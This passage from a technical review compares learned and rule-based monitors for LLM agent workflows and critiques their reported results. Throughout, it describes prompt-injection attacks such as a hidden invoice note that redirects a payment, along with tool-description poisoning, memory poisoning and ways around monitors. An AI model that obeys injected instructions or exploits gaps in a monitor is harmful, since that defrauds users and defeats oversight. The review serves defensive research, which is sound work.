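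Tack and colleagues found that contrastive training tends to give normal images longer embeddings, and they used length as a sign of normality. Skynet might benefit from this tendency by accident, but it could also flag a benign run just because its embedding is unusually long.

### Setting the threshold

Skynet sets *η* at a high quantile of the benign training runs' scores. With a false-positive limit of 1%, about 45 of the 4,494 training runs score above *η*. Zhang and colleagues say that this enforces the limit exactly, but it does so only for the training runs.

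New benign runs are likely to score somewhat higher than the training runs, because k-means placed the centres to keep the training runs' distances small and the encoders were trained on the same runs. A threshold based on the training scores may therefore be too low for new runs and cause more false alarms than planned.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a safer procedure. The designer trains the detector on some of the benign data and keeps *n* other benign runs for calibration. For each new run, the designer calculates

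*p = (1 + number of calibration runs with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)*

and flags the run if *p* is at most *ε*. Zhang and colleagues set aside 562 benign runs for validation, and these could have served as calibration data. With a 1% budget, Skynet would then flag a run if no more than four of the 562 scored as high. If new benign runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the false positive rate is at most 1% on average.

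"On average" here means across many possible sets of calibration runs. A company has only one set, which may be an unlucky one. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that holds with a probability the company chooses, such as 95%, but it can catch fewer anomalies.

In the main test, the simpler method's false positive rate was 0.89%, which is within budget. However, this estimate is based on only five false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be twice the budget.

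### The ablation

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of Skynet one at a time and measured the effect on the combined test, which has 808 anomalous and 562 benign runs. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Recall | Anomalies caught | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Skynet | 94.80% | 766 | 0.71% | 4 |
| No structural encoder | 90.59% | 732 | 0.89% | 5 |
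| No violations | 90.72% | 733 | 1.07% | 6 |
| No workflow-aware rewrites | 93.54% | About 756 | 0.98% | 5 or 6 |
| One cluster | 65.59% | 530 | 0.71% | 4 |

Each part appears to help in the ablation, but the full model's recall there was 5.4 points higher than in the paper's main results, where it caught 722 of the same 808 anomalies (89.36%). Zhang and colleagues say that the ablation was a separate run on the same data, but they don't explain why its results were so much better. The gap is larger than the effect of removing the structural encoder (4.2 points), the violations (4.1) or the rewrites (1.3), so all three reduced versions caught more anomalies than the full model did in the main results.

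A different threshold alone can't explain the gap. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms, whereas the ablation's full model caught more anomalies and raised one fewer false alarm. The encoders or clusters must have differed, perhaps because training starts from random values.

If so, a single run of each version can't separate a component's value from luck. Using the same random starting values for every version would remove some of the luck, but taking out a component also changes the rest of the training. The usual solution is to train each version several times and report the spread, which Zhang and colleagues don't do.

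The false positive rates are even less informative. With 562 benign runs, one false alarm changes the rate by 0.18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues write that removing the violations multiplies the rate by about 1.5 and pushes it over the 1% budget, but this is a difference between four false alarms and six. The 0.98% in the table doesn't match any whole number of false alarms, since five would be 0.89% and six would be 1.07%. It may be an average or a mistake.

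The effect of using one cluster is too large to dismiss in this way. Skynet made 236 fewer detections with one cluster, a drop more than five times the gap between the two runs of the full model. This also seems to be the cleanest comparison, because the designers could change the number of clusters without retraining the encoders.

Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that benign workflows come in many distinct kinds, but the contrastive loss could also explain it. The loss pushes benign runs apart, and Sohn and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the older approach of training a network to keep normal examples near one centre. So a single centre might work badly with these encoders even if all the benign runs were of one kind. The ablation also compares only 1 and 150 clusters, so it doesn't show whether 10 would have been enough.

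Removing the structural encoder tests the value of dependency graphs most directly, but it leaves much of the graph in place. The semantic encoder still passes information along the edges and receives their types, including data flow. If the drop of 34 detections is real, it shows that an extra set of structural measurements is useful. Only a control like Zhao's rewired edges could show whether the particular sources matter too.

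Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about the violations, which they present as the main difference between Skynet and other contrastive methods. They write that when the ablation replaced the violations with random changes, recall "collapses" on the agents' own failures and on attacks that closely resemble benign runs. No row of the ablation matches that description. The nearest one removes the violations altogether, and they call the loss of recall in that row modest.

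Total recall could hide a large drop in a small category. Zhang and colleagues describe two groups as closest to benign runs, indirect prompt injections and the agents' own failures on ATBench, which together contain 212 runs. If all 33 lost detections came from these groups and nothing else changed, recall there would have fallen by about 16 points, a substantial loss. They don't break the ablation down by category, so the table doesn't show whether this happened.

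The row for the workflow-aware rewrites is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The loss needs a harmless copy of each run, so something must have replaced the rewrites, but Zhang and colleagues don't say what. If they used the usual random changes, the workflow-aware rewrites gained only about ten detections over a much simpler method.

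## Detectors that score agents, messages and step sequences

Skynet gives a whole workflow one score, so an alarm shows that a run was unusual but not which agent or step made it unusual. Other learned detectors score each agent in a group that exchanges messages, or process the steps of a run as a sequence. They also use the text that agents write, which Skynet's encoders do not receive.

### GUARDIAN removes an agent after each round

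Zhou and colleagues built GUARDIAN for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Its graph has one node for each agent in each round, so four agents and three rounds give twelve nodes. Edges run from an agent's answer to the agents that read it in the next round. After each round, GUARDIAN goes through these steps:

1. A language model called BERT turns each answer into an embedding, which becomes the node's attributes.
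2. A graph encoder with two layers mixes each node's embedding with those of nodes up to two edges away.
3. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the graphs of all the rounds so far into a compact representation of the latest one.
4. One decoder tries to reproduce the answers' embeddings from that representation, and another tries to reproduce the edges.
5. Each agent receives a score that rises with the decoders' errors on its answer and its edges.
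6. The agent with the highest score leaves the debate, and the others carry on.

The compact representation has room for the common patterns in a debate but not for every oddity, so the decoders should do worst on unusual agents. Training minimises

*L = α·L_att + (1−α)·L_stru + λ·L_GIB*

Here *L_att* is the mean squared error on the embeddings, *L_stru* is the error in predicting which edges exist, and *L_GIB* penalises representations that keep more information than necessary. Accuracy was highest when *α* was between 0.3 and 0.5. If every agent reads every other agent's answers, they all have the same edges, and any difference between their scores must come from the text.

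GUARDIAN needs no labels and no collection of benign runs. It trains on the earlier rounds of the debate it is monitoring, leaving out agents it has already removed. An attack in the first round can therefore get into the training data.

In one worked example, four agents disagree about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN first removes a malicious agent. The other three still disagree, and GUARDIAN then removes one that has hallucinated. The remaining two agree on the correct answer.

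The main experiments date from 2025 and used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Each debate had four agents. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 questions per dataset and ran each test three times. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when one agent was told to argue for a wrong answer. MMLU tests general knowledge, MATH contains competition math problems, and FEVER tests the ability to judge whether evidence supports a claim.

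| Method | MMLU | MATH | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without a defence | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| DyLAN | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 80.5% | 71.3% | 38.5% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

GUARDIAN does far better than an undefended debate, but so does DyLAN, which picks useful agents and stops when they agree, without looking for attackers. Their scores differ by about two points at most, which could easily be chance with 100 questions.

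Using earlier rounds doesn't always help. On MATH, with GPT-3.5-turbo and no attacker, the full version of GUARDIAN fell from 56.2% accuracy with four agents to 45.5% with seven, while the version that used only the current round improved from 49.3% to 53.2%. On the other three datasets, the full version still led by about one percentage point or less with seven agents.

Zhou and colleagues also report a detection rate, which averages 80% across four datasets and three kinds of fault. It measures how often the agent that GUARDIAN removed was at fault, with more weight on early rounds, so it is closer to precision than to recall. If one of four agents was at fault, a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. The rate doesn't show how often GUARDIAN would remove an agent from a debate with no faults.

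### G-Safeguard learns from labelled attackers

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a supervised detector. After each round of messages, the detector builds a graph with one node per agent. Each node holds an embedding of what the agent has said so far, and each edge holds an embedding of the messages that passed along it. A graph network then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing edges of flagged agents so that other agents stop receiving their messages.

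Wang and colleagues took the training data from systems of GPT-4o-mini agents in which they had planted the attackers, so they knew each agent's correct label. They used three kinds of attack: instructions to spread wrong answers to quiz questions, malicious tool content, and false records in an agent's memory.

They measured the share of agents with malicious or incorrect output. The table shows this for systems with a star layout.

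| Attack | Agents' model | Before any messages | After three rounds | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (CSQA, a common-sense quiz) | GPT-4o-mini | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| Tool attack | GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| False memories | GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Tool attack | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard kept the share close to its initial level. It stopped the attack from spreading, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent the attack from compromising the first agents.

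As the last row shows, G-Safeguard does not always help agents built on models absent from its training. It did help in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, and they write that it generalises across models. But under tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of bad agents was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts they tried, possibly because it cut off honest agents whose messages would have corrected the others.

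The detector transferred better to larger groups. Wang and colleagues trained it on systems of eight agents and applied it to systems of up to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the share after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%.

### BlindGuard and XG-Guard learn from benign conversations

A supervised detector may fail on attacks unlike those in its training data. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on normal conversations alone. The detector describes each agent with three embeddings: the agent's own answer, the average of its neighbours' answers, and the average of the whole system.

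Training still needs bad examples, so the software makes some by adding noise to the embeddings of randomly chosen agents:

*x̃ = x + α·‖x‖·u*

The original embedding is *x*, *‖x‖* is its length, *u* is a random direction, and *α* sets the amount of noise. A contrastive loss then pulls the embeddings of normal agents together and pushes the noisy ones away. This takes much less work than designing realistic faults, the approach used for Skynet, but a random direction may not correspond to anything an attacker would write.

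After training, an agent's score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents in the system, so the agent least like the others scores highest.

Miao and colleagues tested six combinations of attack and dataset on four layouts. BlindGuard's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, while G-Safeguard, which had labels for the same kinds of attack, scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as comparable in most cases, with values above 0.80, but only 11 of the 24 values they report for it exceed 0.80.

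BlindGuard did better, however, when the attack was new to G-Safeguard. On memory attacks, a version of G-Safeguard trained only on prompt injection scored 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for BlindGuard. This is the best evidence in the group for training on benign data, although it comes from a single dataset.

Both detectors represent an agent's whole answer with one embedding, which can hide a short malicious phrase in a long, harmless message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) addresses this with XG-Guard, which embeds each word or piece of a word as well as the whole answer. XG-Guard then averages all the agents' representations to get the conversation's theme, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. Training again uses only benign conversations and teaches the network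 to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and not with that of another.

XG-Guard has a score from the complete answer, *s_a*, and one from the words, *s_w*. After putting them on the same scale, it combines them as

*s = s_a + Cov(s_a, s_w)·s_w*

The covariance is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together across agents. When they conflict, it is negative and reverses the effect of the word score. For tool attacks on a tree of agents, Pan and colleagues' formula achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.907 without the word score. A simple average of the two scores achieved 0.483, slightly worse than chance.

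Across the same 24 kinds of test, XG-Guard scored from 0.87 to nearly 1.00. Two of the values are slightly below 0.90, although Pan and colleagues say that it always exceeded that. A higher ROC-AUC also didn't always mean that fewer agents gave bad output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in a star layout, XG-Guard had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 and BlindGuard had 0.71. Yet 11.7% of agents gave bad output with XG-Guard, compared with 10.3% with BlindGuard and 15.0% with no defence.

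The word scores also serve as explanations. In two published examples, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which would help someone reviewing an alarm. It sometimes highlights punctuation too, because the embedding of a comma can include meaning from nearby words. Pan and colleagues don't measure how often these explanations are right.

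BlindGuard and XG-Guard both compare an agent with a group that includes the attackers, so they depend on most agents behaving correctly. If most of the group has already accepted a false claim, an agent that hasn't accepted it is the outlier.

The test setup also makes detection easier than it would be in practice. Miao and colleagues put exactly three attackers in each system, and both detectors flag the three highest-scoring agents. A company wouldn't know how many attackers there were, and this rule would isolate three innocent agents in every benign run. The experiments measure how well the detectors find attackers in a group that contains some, but they don't test whether the detectors can determine when to raise an alarm.

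### LumiMAS reads the log of the whole system

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) treats a run as a sequence. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, every language model call, and every tool use. Two autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input, process this log in order. One receives measurements of each agent's work, such as its duration, token count and number of tool calls, while the other receives an embedding of each language model output. A third autoencoder combines their compressed representations, and LumiMAS raises an alarm if this third autoencoder's reconstruction error is too high.

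Solomon and colleagues generated more than 2,000 benign runs for each of seven applications and trained separate detectors for each. They chose the alarm threshold using 200 more runs, half of which contained failures, so the method needs some labelled failures even though its networks train on benign data. The table shows the combined detector's results with GPT-4o-mini agents on the CrewAI platform. Each test set had 100 failed and 100 benign runs.

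| Failure | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| Direct prompt injection (mean of three attacks) | 84.2% | 23.8% |
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% |

The strong result for indirect injection was against a website that lured the agent into following one false link after another, which makes a run unusually long and repetitive. LogBERT, a detector that models only the sequence of log events, did about as well, with 97.0% recall and a 5.2% false positive rate. An injection that changed one account number and added no steps would be a much harder test.

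For memory poisoning, the detector that combined text with run measurements flagged benign runs more often than poisoned ones. The text autoencoder alone did better, at 71.2% recall and 28.2% false positives, because the attack changes what agents write but has little effect on time or token use.

LumiMAS takes less than a tenth of a second per run on average, so it could check every run. Having a language model then review the alarms cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average.

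Some changes to the application, such as replacing a tool, require retraining. In *MAStitch*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues call this dependence on training logs a limit on practical use. Their alternative needs no training. Language models compare each agent's log with its assigned role, task and tools, and another model looks for problems that span several agents. The method classified 90% of test runs correctly, with a false positive rate of 7.8%, but its language-model calls add a cost to every run.

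### Trajectory Guard compares a plan with its task

LumiMAS learns what is normal for one application. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, instead asks whether an agent's sequence of steps suits the task it was given. One network turns the task into 128 numbers. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The training loss is

*L = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5·L_rec*

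The first term, where *d* is distance, is zero when a task is at least 1 closer to its own plan than to another task's plan. The second term, *L_rec*, is the reconstruction error, which should be high for a badly formed plan.

Advani trained the detector on 5,752 good plans and had GPT-5 corrupt others by inserting one to three unsuitable steps. In one corrupted plan, the agent closes the music app halfway through a search for new songs. On these synthetic tests, the detector had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, which works out to a false positive rate of about 5%. Using simple averages of the step embeddings instead, the best standard detector had a recall of only 0.57, partly because averaging dilutes a single bad step.

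Inserting steps also makes plans longer, so the detector could identify some of the altered plans by length alone. It is less accurate on long plans, which Advani attributes to the limited information that 128 numbers can hold.

Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When. Neither test set included benign runs, so the false positive rate can't be measured, and the detector may have reacted partly to unfamiliar tools or formatting.

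### DriftNet finds the injection and labels the steps it affected

DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, September 2026) classifies the run as a whole and labels every step in it. A step can be benign, an injection point (where the malicious instruction arrived), hijacked (where the agent acted for the attacker) or a failed injection (where the agent saw the instruction but did not follow it). Someone investigating an alarm would then know which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

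The input for each step is an embedding of the tool's name, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the result. Four extra features record whether the arguments contain email addresses or web addresses, and whether these are outside the user's known contacts and sites. A small Transformer processes all the steps together, so it can use a later action to help interpret an earlier result.

DriftNet requires very detailed labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained it on 9,081 synthetic single-agent runs from their AgentDrift collection, in which every step is labeled. They tested it on 1,722 runs with different task templates. The table compares DriftNet with a simple model that uses six counts and flags, such as the number of steps and suspicious keywords.

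| Type of run | Number | Flagged by simple model | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: agent obeys until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Attack: agent obeys for a step or two, then recovers | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Attack: agent obeys after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent resists the injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless content that resembles an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
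| Ordinary run | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

DriftNet also located the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The most useful comparison is between injections the agent obeyed and those it resisted. Both contain malicious text, so a keyword filter would often confuse them, and DriftNet has to use what the agent did next to tell them apart.

These numbers probably overstate how well DriftNet would do on real traffic. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated all the runs, which have only 3 to 11 steps. Each run also belongs to an invented user with an employer and contacts, and runs from the same user tend to have the same label. A lookup based only on the user's identity classified 86.9% of test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common label. DriftNet receives names and addresses as part of the text, so it may have learned some of this pattern. Pinjari and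 Saint-Germain point out that this wouldn't explain how it finds the right step within a run.

### What each design loses

| Detector | Unit scored | Labels or training data needed | Text or structure used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Agent in each round | None beyond the current debate | Text and message links | Agent to remove |
| G-Safeguard | Agent after each round | Labelled attackers | Text and message links | Attack probability for each agent |
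| BlindGuard | Agent | Benign conversations | Text and message links | Ranking of agents |
| XG-Guard | Agent and word | Benign conversations | Text, word by word, and message links | Ranking of agents, with a score for each word |
| LumiMAS | Whole run | Benign runs, and labelled failures for the threshold | Text, run measurements and order | Alarm for the run |
| Trajectory Guard | Plan and its task | Good plans, and synthetic bad ones for the threshold | Text and order | Alarm for the plan |
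| DriftNet | Run and step | A label for every step | Text, order and known contacts | Verdict on the run and a label for each step |

Removing an agent works well in a debate because the agents are interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs no separate roles, so three could complete the task without the fourth. In the invoice assistant, the reader agent passes on the attacker's account number, but it is also the only agent that reads the invoice. A replacement would read the same document and might well make the same mistake. The fault comes from the document, which has no node in any of these agent graphs.

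Comparing an agent with the group is also less meaningful in a pipeline. The reader, planner and payment agents write about different things even in normal runs, so an agent's distance from the group average may mostly reflect its role. Labeled training data might help with this. G-Safeguard, which uses such data, identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy in a test with role-playing agents.

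These defences also act between rounds, which is too late for some workflows. In a debate, the remaining agents can recover in the next round, but the invoice assistant goes through its steps only once. A detector that waits for the payment agent's report would flag the problem after the money has been sent.

A sequence model doesn't require agents to be interchangeable, but it has to infer which earlier step supplied each value. In both invoice runs, the vendor lookup comes just before the payment, so the order of these two steps doesn't distinguish the runs. The account number in the text could, but an embedding that condenses a whole step into a few hundred numbers may not preserve every digit.

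DriftNet partly avoids this problem by comparing addresses with the contact list before the network processes them. Its errors suggest that it relies heavily on this comparison. In 11 of the 12 attacks it missed, the hijacked actions were internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, which the four features don't capture. To apply the same idea to the invoice, a designer would have to add the vendors' bank accounts to the contact list.

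When steps run in parallel, their logged order depends partly on chance, and a sequence model may also treat a harmless change of order as unusual. A dependency graph without time edges would be the same in either order. Trajectory Guard and DriftNet were trained mainly or entirely on single-agent runs, so their training data included few or no interleaved logs.

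## Checking a workflow against rules, permissions and plans

Part of DriftNet's accuracy comes from comparing the addresses in a tool call with a list of known contacts. Some monitors use only explicit tests like this. They check whether a run breaks a rule, whereas Skynet measures how far the run is from benign ones.

For the invoice assistant, one such rule is "a payment account must come from the vendor record". The monitor allows the payment only if

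*account paid in step 7 ∈ accounts returned in step 6*

The benign run passes and the attacked run fails, so the monitor can stop the call before any money moves. It can also explain the alarm by naming the number, the rule and the document the number came from.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a more general version. Every value *v* carries a set of sources *O(v)* and a trust level *τ(v)*. When an agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and the lowest of their trust levels. Before a tool call, the monitor checks each argument *i* for two conditions:

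*τ(v) ≥ τ_i* and *O(v) ∩ F_i = ∅*

Here *τ_i* is the minimum trust for that argument and *F_i* is the set of forbidden sources. The company can forbid the invoice as a source for the account number but allow it for the amount. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also records a source for each argument, treats any source it can't identify as adversarial. That is a safe default, but it can block legitimate values whose origin the log didn't record.

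The invoice rule also has gaps. An attacker who is a registered vendor could trick the assistant into looking up the attacker's own record, and the account would then come from the vendor database, as the rule requires. To catch this, the company would need a second rule that ties the vendor to a purchase order. The invoice rule would also reject an honest first payment to a supplier who isn't in the database yet. Someone has to foresee all these cases, so much of the research is about getting rules without relying on a person to think of them.

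### Rules mined from benign runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from benign runs. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a company can record at the gateway between an agent and its tools without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues use TraceAegis as a baseline for Skynet.

Their main example is a clinic agent. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks another tool which departments to recommend, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. TraceAegis handles this as follows:

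1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position the tool has in any benign run, and adjusts the levels until they agree across runs. The keyword tool gets level 1, the recommendation tool level 2 and all the departments level 3.
2. It cuts each run into execution units that take one tool from each level. The patient's run becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
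3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. For a new run, TraceAegis checks the order. It raises an alarm if a unit's sequence never occurred in the benign runs.
5. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rule. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails here.

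TraceAegis doesn't suit the invoice assistant very well. It assumes that a tool directly influences only tools one level below it, but the amount goes from the invoice (level 1) straight to the payment (level 3). The mined conditions also describe which values usually go with an action, whereas the invoice rule compares two values within a single run. Under the published matching instructions, a set of conditions passes if just one item is similar, so a wrong account number might pass because the vendor name is correct.

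To test the system, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs have a new, malicious sequence of calls, and the other half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as psychiatry for back pain.

The table compares TraceAegis with the same language models judging runs without the mined rules. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall, which imply 300 benign test runs per scenario.

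| Scenario and model | Recall, plain judge | Recall, TraceAegis | False positives, plain judge | False positives, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| Procurement, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
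| Procurement, Gemma-3-27B | 34.7% | 71.3% | 0.7% | 21.7% |

TraceAegis improves recall in all six rows, but it also flags more benign runs in four of them. Even with the two stronger models, a company with 10,000 benign runs a month would get roughly 330 to 770 false alarms.

The order check depends much less on the model than the meaning check does. In the procurement scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with a new sequence with each of the five models. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 runs with familiar sequences, depending on the model.

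Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed in the clinic scenario. Without levels, the DeepSeek version flagged 49% of benign runs, and the GPT-OSS version flagged 74% of benign runs but only 58% of abnormal ones. They explain that without execution units, the language model mixes several department visits into one muddled rule.

The other ablation, which drops the conditions, is harder to interpret. A run counts as abnormal if it fails either check, so removing one should only reduce the number of alarms. Yet the DeepSeek version's false alarms rose from 10 to 31. Its recall was still 91.7%, although half of the abnormal runs have familiar sequences, which the remaining check should not flag. Something else, probably the model's own judgment, must have replaced the conditions.

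In the last test, a technology company's internal red team (staff who play the attacker) attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The team hid a payload in a configuration file that the agent would read. In some runs, the payload made the agent write its report before checking the code's behaviour. In others, it replaced a link to code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 path anomalies (94.3%). Liu and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for this test. The agent also follows a fixed five-stage workflow, which makes a change of order unusually easy to spot.

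### Trust labels that follow the data

Mined rules describe what agents usually do. A designer can instead decide which information deserves trust and let software work out the consequences, a method with a long history in program analysis. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, apply it to agents by treating a run as if it were a program. Their system, AgentArmor, builds three graphs:

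- The control-flow graph shows the order of events and which earlier text led the agent to choose each tool.
- The data-flow graph shows where each argument came from and what each tool read or wrote. A registry of tools fills in effects that the log leaves out, such as the folder that `git_clone` creates on disk.
- The program dependence graph combines the reasons for each tool choice with the data flows, and leaves out mere order.

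AgentArmor then labels the nodes of the program dependence graph with a confidentiality level and an integrity level, each low, medium or high. The registry supplies labels for known tools and data. Other nodes inherit theirs along the edges, and a node with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. An edge from *u* to *v* is legal only if

*conf(u) ≤ conf(v)* and *int(u) ≥ int(v)*

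The first condition stops private data from reaching a less private destination. The second stops untrusted data from reaching a destination that requires trusted data.

Each argument has its own node, so the company could require high integrity for the account number and accept low integrity for the amount. An account number from the invoice would then break the second condition. However, the payment agent looks up the vendor by a name from the invoice. If the vendor record inherited that name's low integrity, the monitor would block every honest payment. To avoid this, the registry would have to label the record trustworthy however the agent found it, which would again help an attacker who is a registered vendor.

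On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate to 3%. Agents completed 72% of ordinary tasks with AgentArmor and 73% without it. Across nine kinds of attack, it detected 93% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, with a 2% false positive rate, and 85% on GPT-4o-mini, with an 8% false positive rate.

AgentArmor did worst on attacks that the paper calls "direct", catching only 40% of them with GPT-4o. In these cases, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as a landlord's notice, so AgentArmor trusted the whole document, including the extra command in it. A stricter setting forbids agents to follow such documents, which catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate tasks.

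An AgentArmor alarm ends the whole run, so the user's own task fails too. The checks are slow, at about 21 seconds per task, and building the graph takes about 70% of that time. A language model infers the dependencies, so AgentArmor is open to the misled-builder problem.

### What the user authorised

AuthGraph, the two-graph defence from *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang et al., May 2026), has the same first author as AgentArmor and was designed to address that problem. Its second graph records what the user authorised. A planning model writes this graph from only the user's request and the list of available tools, so injected text can't reach it.

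The authorisation graph lists the expected tools in order and names the allowed source of each important argument. For the invoice assistant, it might contain these entries:

| Argument | Allowed source |
|---|---|
| Invoice to fetch | The user's request |
| Vendor to look up | The fetched invoice |
| Amount to pay | The fetched invoice |
| Account to pay | The vendor lookup |

The planning model would have written the last entry, the invoice rule, without help from a security expert. The rule is fairly easy to derive from the task, but nothing guarantees that the model will include it. Wang and colleagues warn the model in its instructions that if it leaves out an argument's source, the checker will silently skip that argument.

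AuthGraph then compares the graphs in three ways. Software blocks unauthorised tools once the plan is complete. A language model judges other unexpected calls, and may accept a harmless extra step such as checking the date. Finally, AuthGraph uses the tools' raw output to check where each argument came from, which limits the damage if the graph builder is misled.

Some tasks require decisions that can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to star every code repository that has no stars, the agent first has to check how many stars each one has. The planner can mark a step that depends on such a decision and write a further plan once the results arrive, using only tools it named at the start.

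With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph cut attack success from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 76%. Removing the check on arguments raised attack success to 18%, which is some of the better evidence that tracking the source of a value adds protection beyond checking which tools an agent uses. Removing the model's judgment of unexpected tools raised attack success slightly more, to 21%.

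AuthGraph might not stop the invoice attack. When it can't find the account number in the vendor record, it asks a language model, whose published instructions allow a rejection only if the model can quote an injected command from the trusted tool's output. The vendor record contains no such command, so a model that followed these instructions literally would approve the payment. Wang and colleagues' example of a fake flight code has the same problem, although they describe AuthGraph as catching the fake code. Treating a failed exact match as a violation would be safer for account numbers, since agents have no reason to rephrase them.

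The isolated planner isn't completely safe from attackers either, because it has to read tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can't change these descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act*, an ICML 2026 paper, shows that a poisoned description can steer a planner even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool.

### Plans made before the agent reads any data

AuthGraph checks the agent's calls against a plan, but the agent still chooses them freely. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent carry out a plan instead. Before reading any outside data, a language model draws a tool dependency graph, in which each node is a tool call and each edge shows that one call needs another's output. It leaves blank any arguments that depend on results it doesn't have yet, and the agent fills them in as it works through the graph in order.

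After planning, the agent may add only read-only calls, such as opening another file. An instruction on a web page to send money has no effect if the plan includes no payment. An and colleagues regard the added calls as safe, even when the agent visits a website the attacker chose. That seems too lenient, because a web request can carry private data in its URL.

The invoice attack is a harder problem because the plan already includes a payment. An and colleagues address this kind of overlap by prompting the agent, when it fills in the blanks, to put any instruction it finds in the data into a separate new call. The software doesn't execute that call but returns a fake success message. The agent then treats the instruction as done and fills in the planned payment as the user intended.

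This might not work on the white text in the invoice, which says that the vendor has changed banks but doesn't order a separate payment. The agent could treat this claim as information and put the new account number into the blank. An edge from the vendor lookup to the payment wouldn't prevent that, because the payment also needs the amount from the invoice. The plan would have to specify a source for each argument, as AuthGraph's does.

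In tests with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, IPIGuard reduced average attack success from 13.16% to 0.69%. Agents using it completed 67.01% of ordinary tasks, compared with 68.04% without a defence, but used more than twice as many tokens. Under the strongest attack, the plan alone kept attack success to 3.18%, but agents completed only 52.58% of ordinary tasks. Allowing extra read-only calls raised task completion to 64.95% and attack success to 4.77%, and adding the fake calls then reduced attack success to 0.64%.

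However, AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Their benchmark has 60 longer tasks that all require this. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

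### Known attack paths and human review

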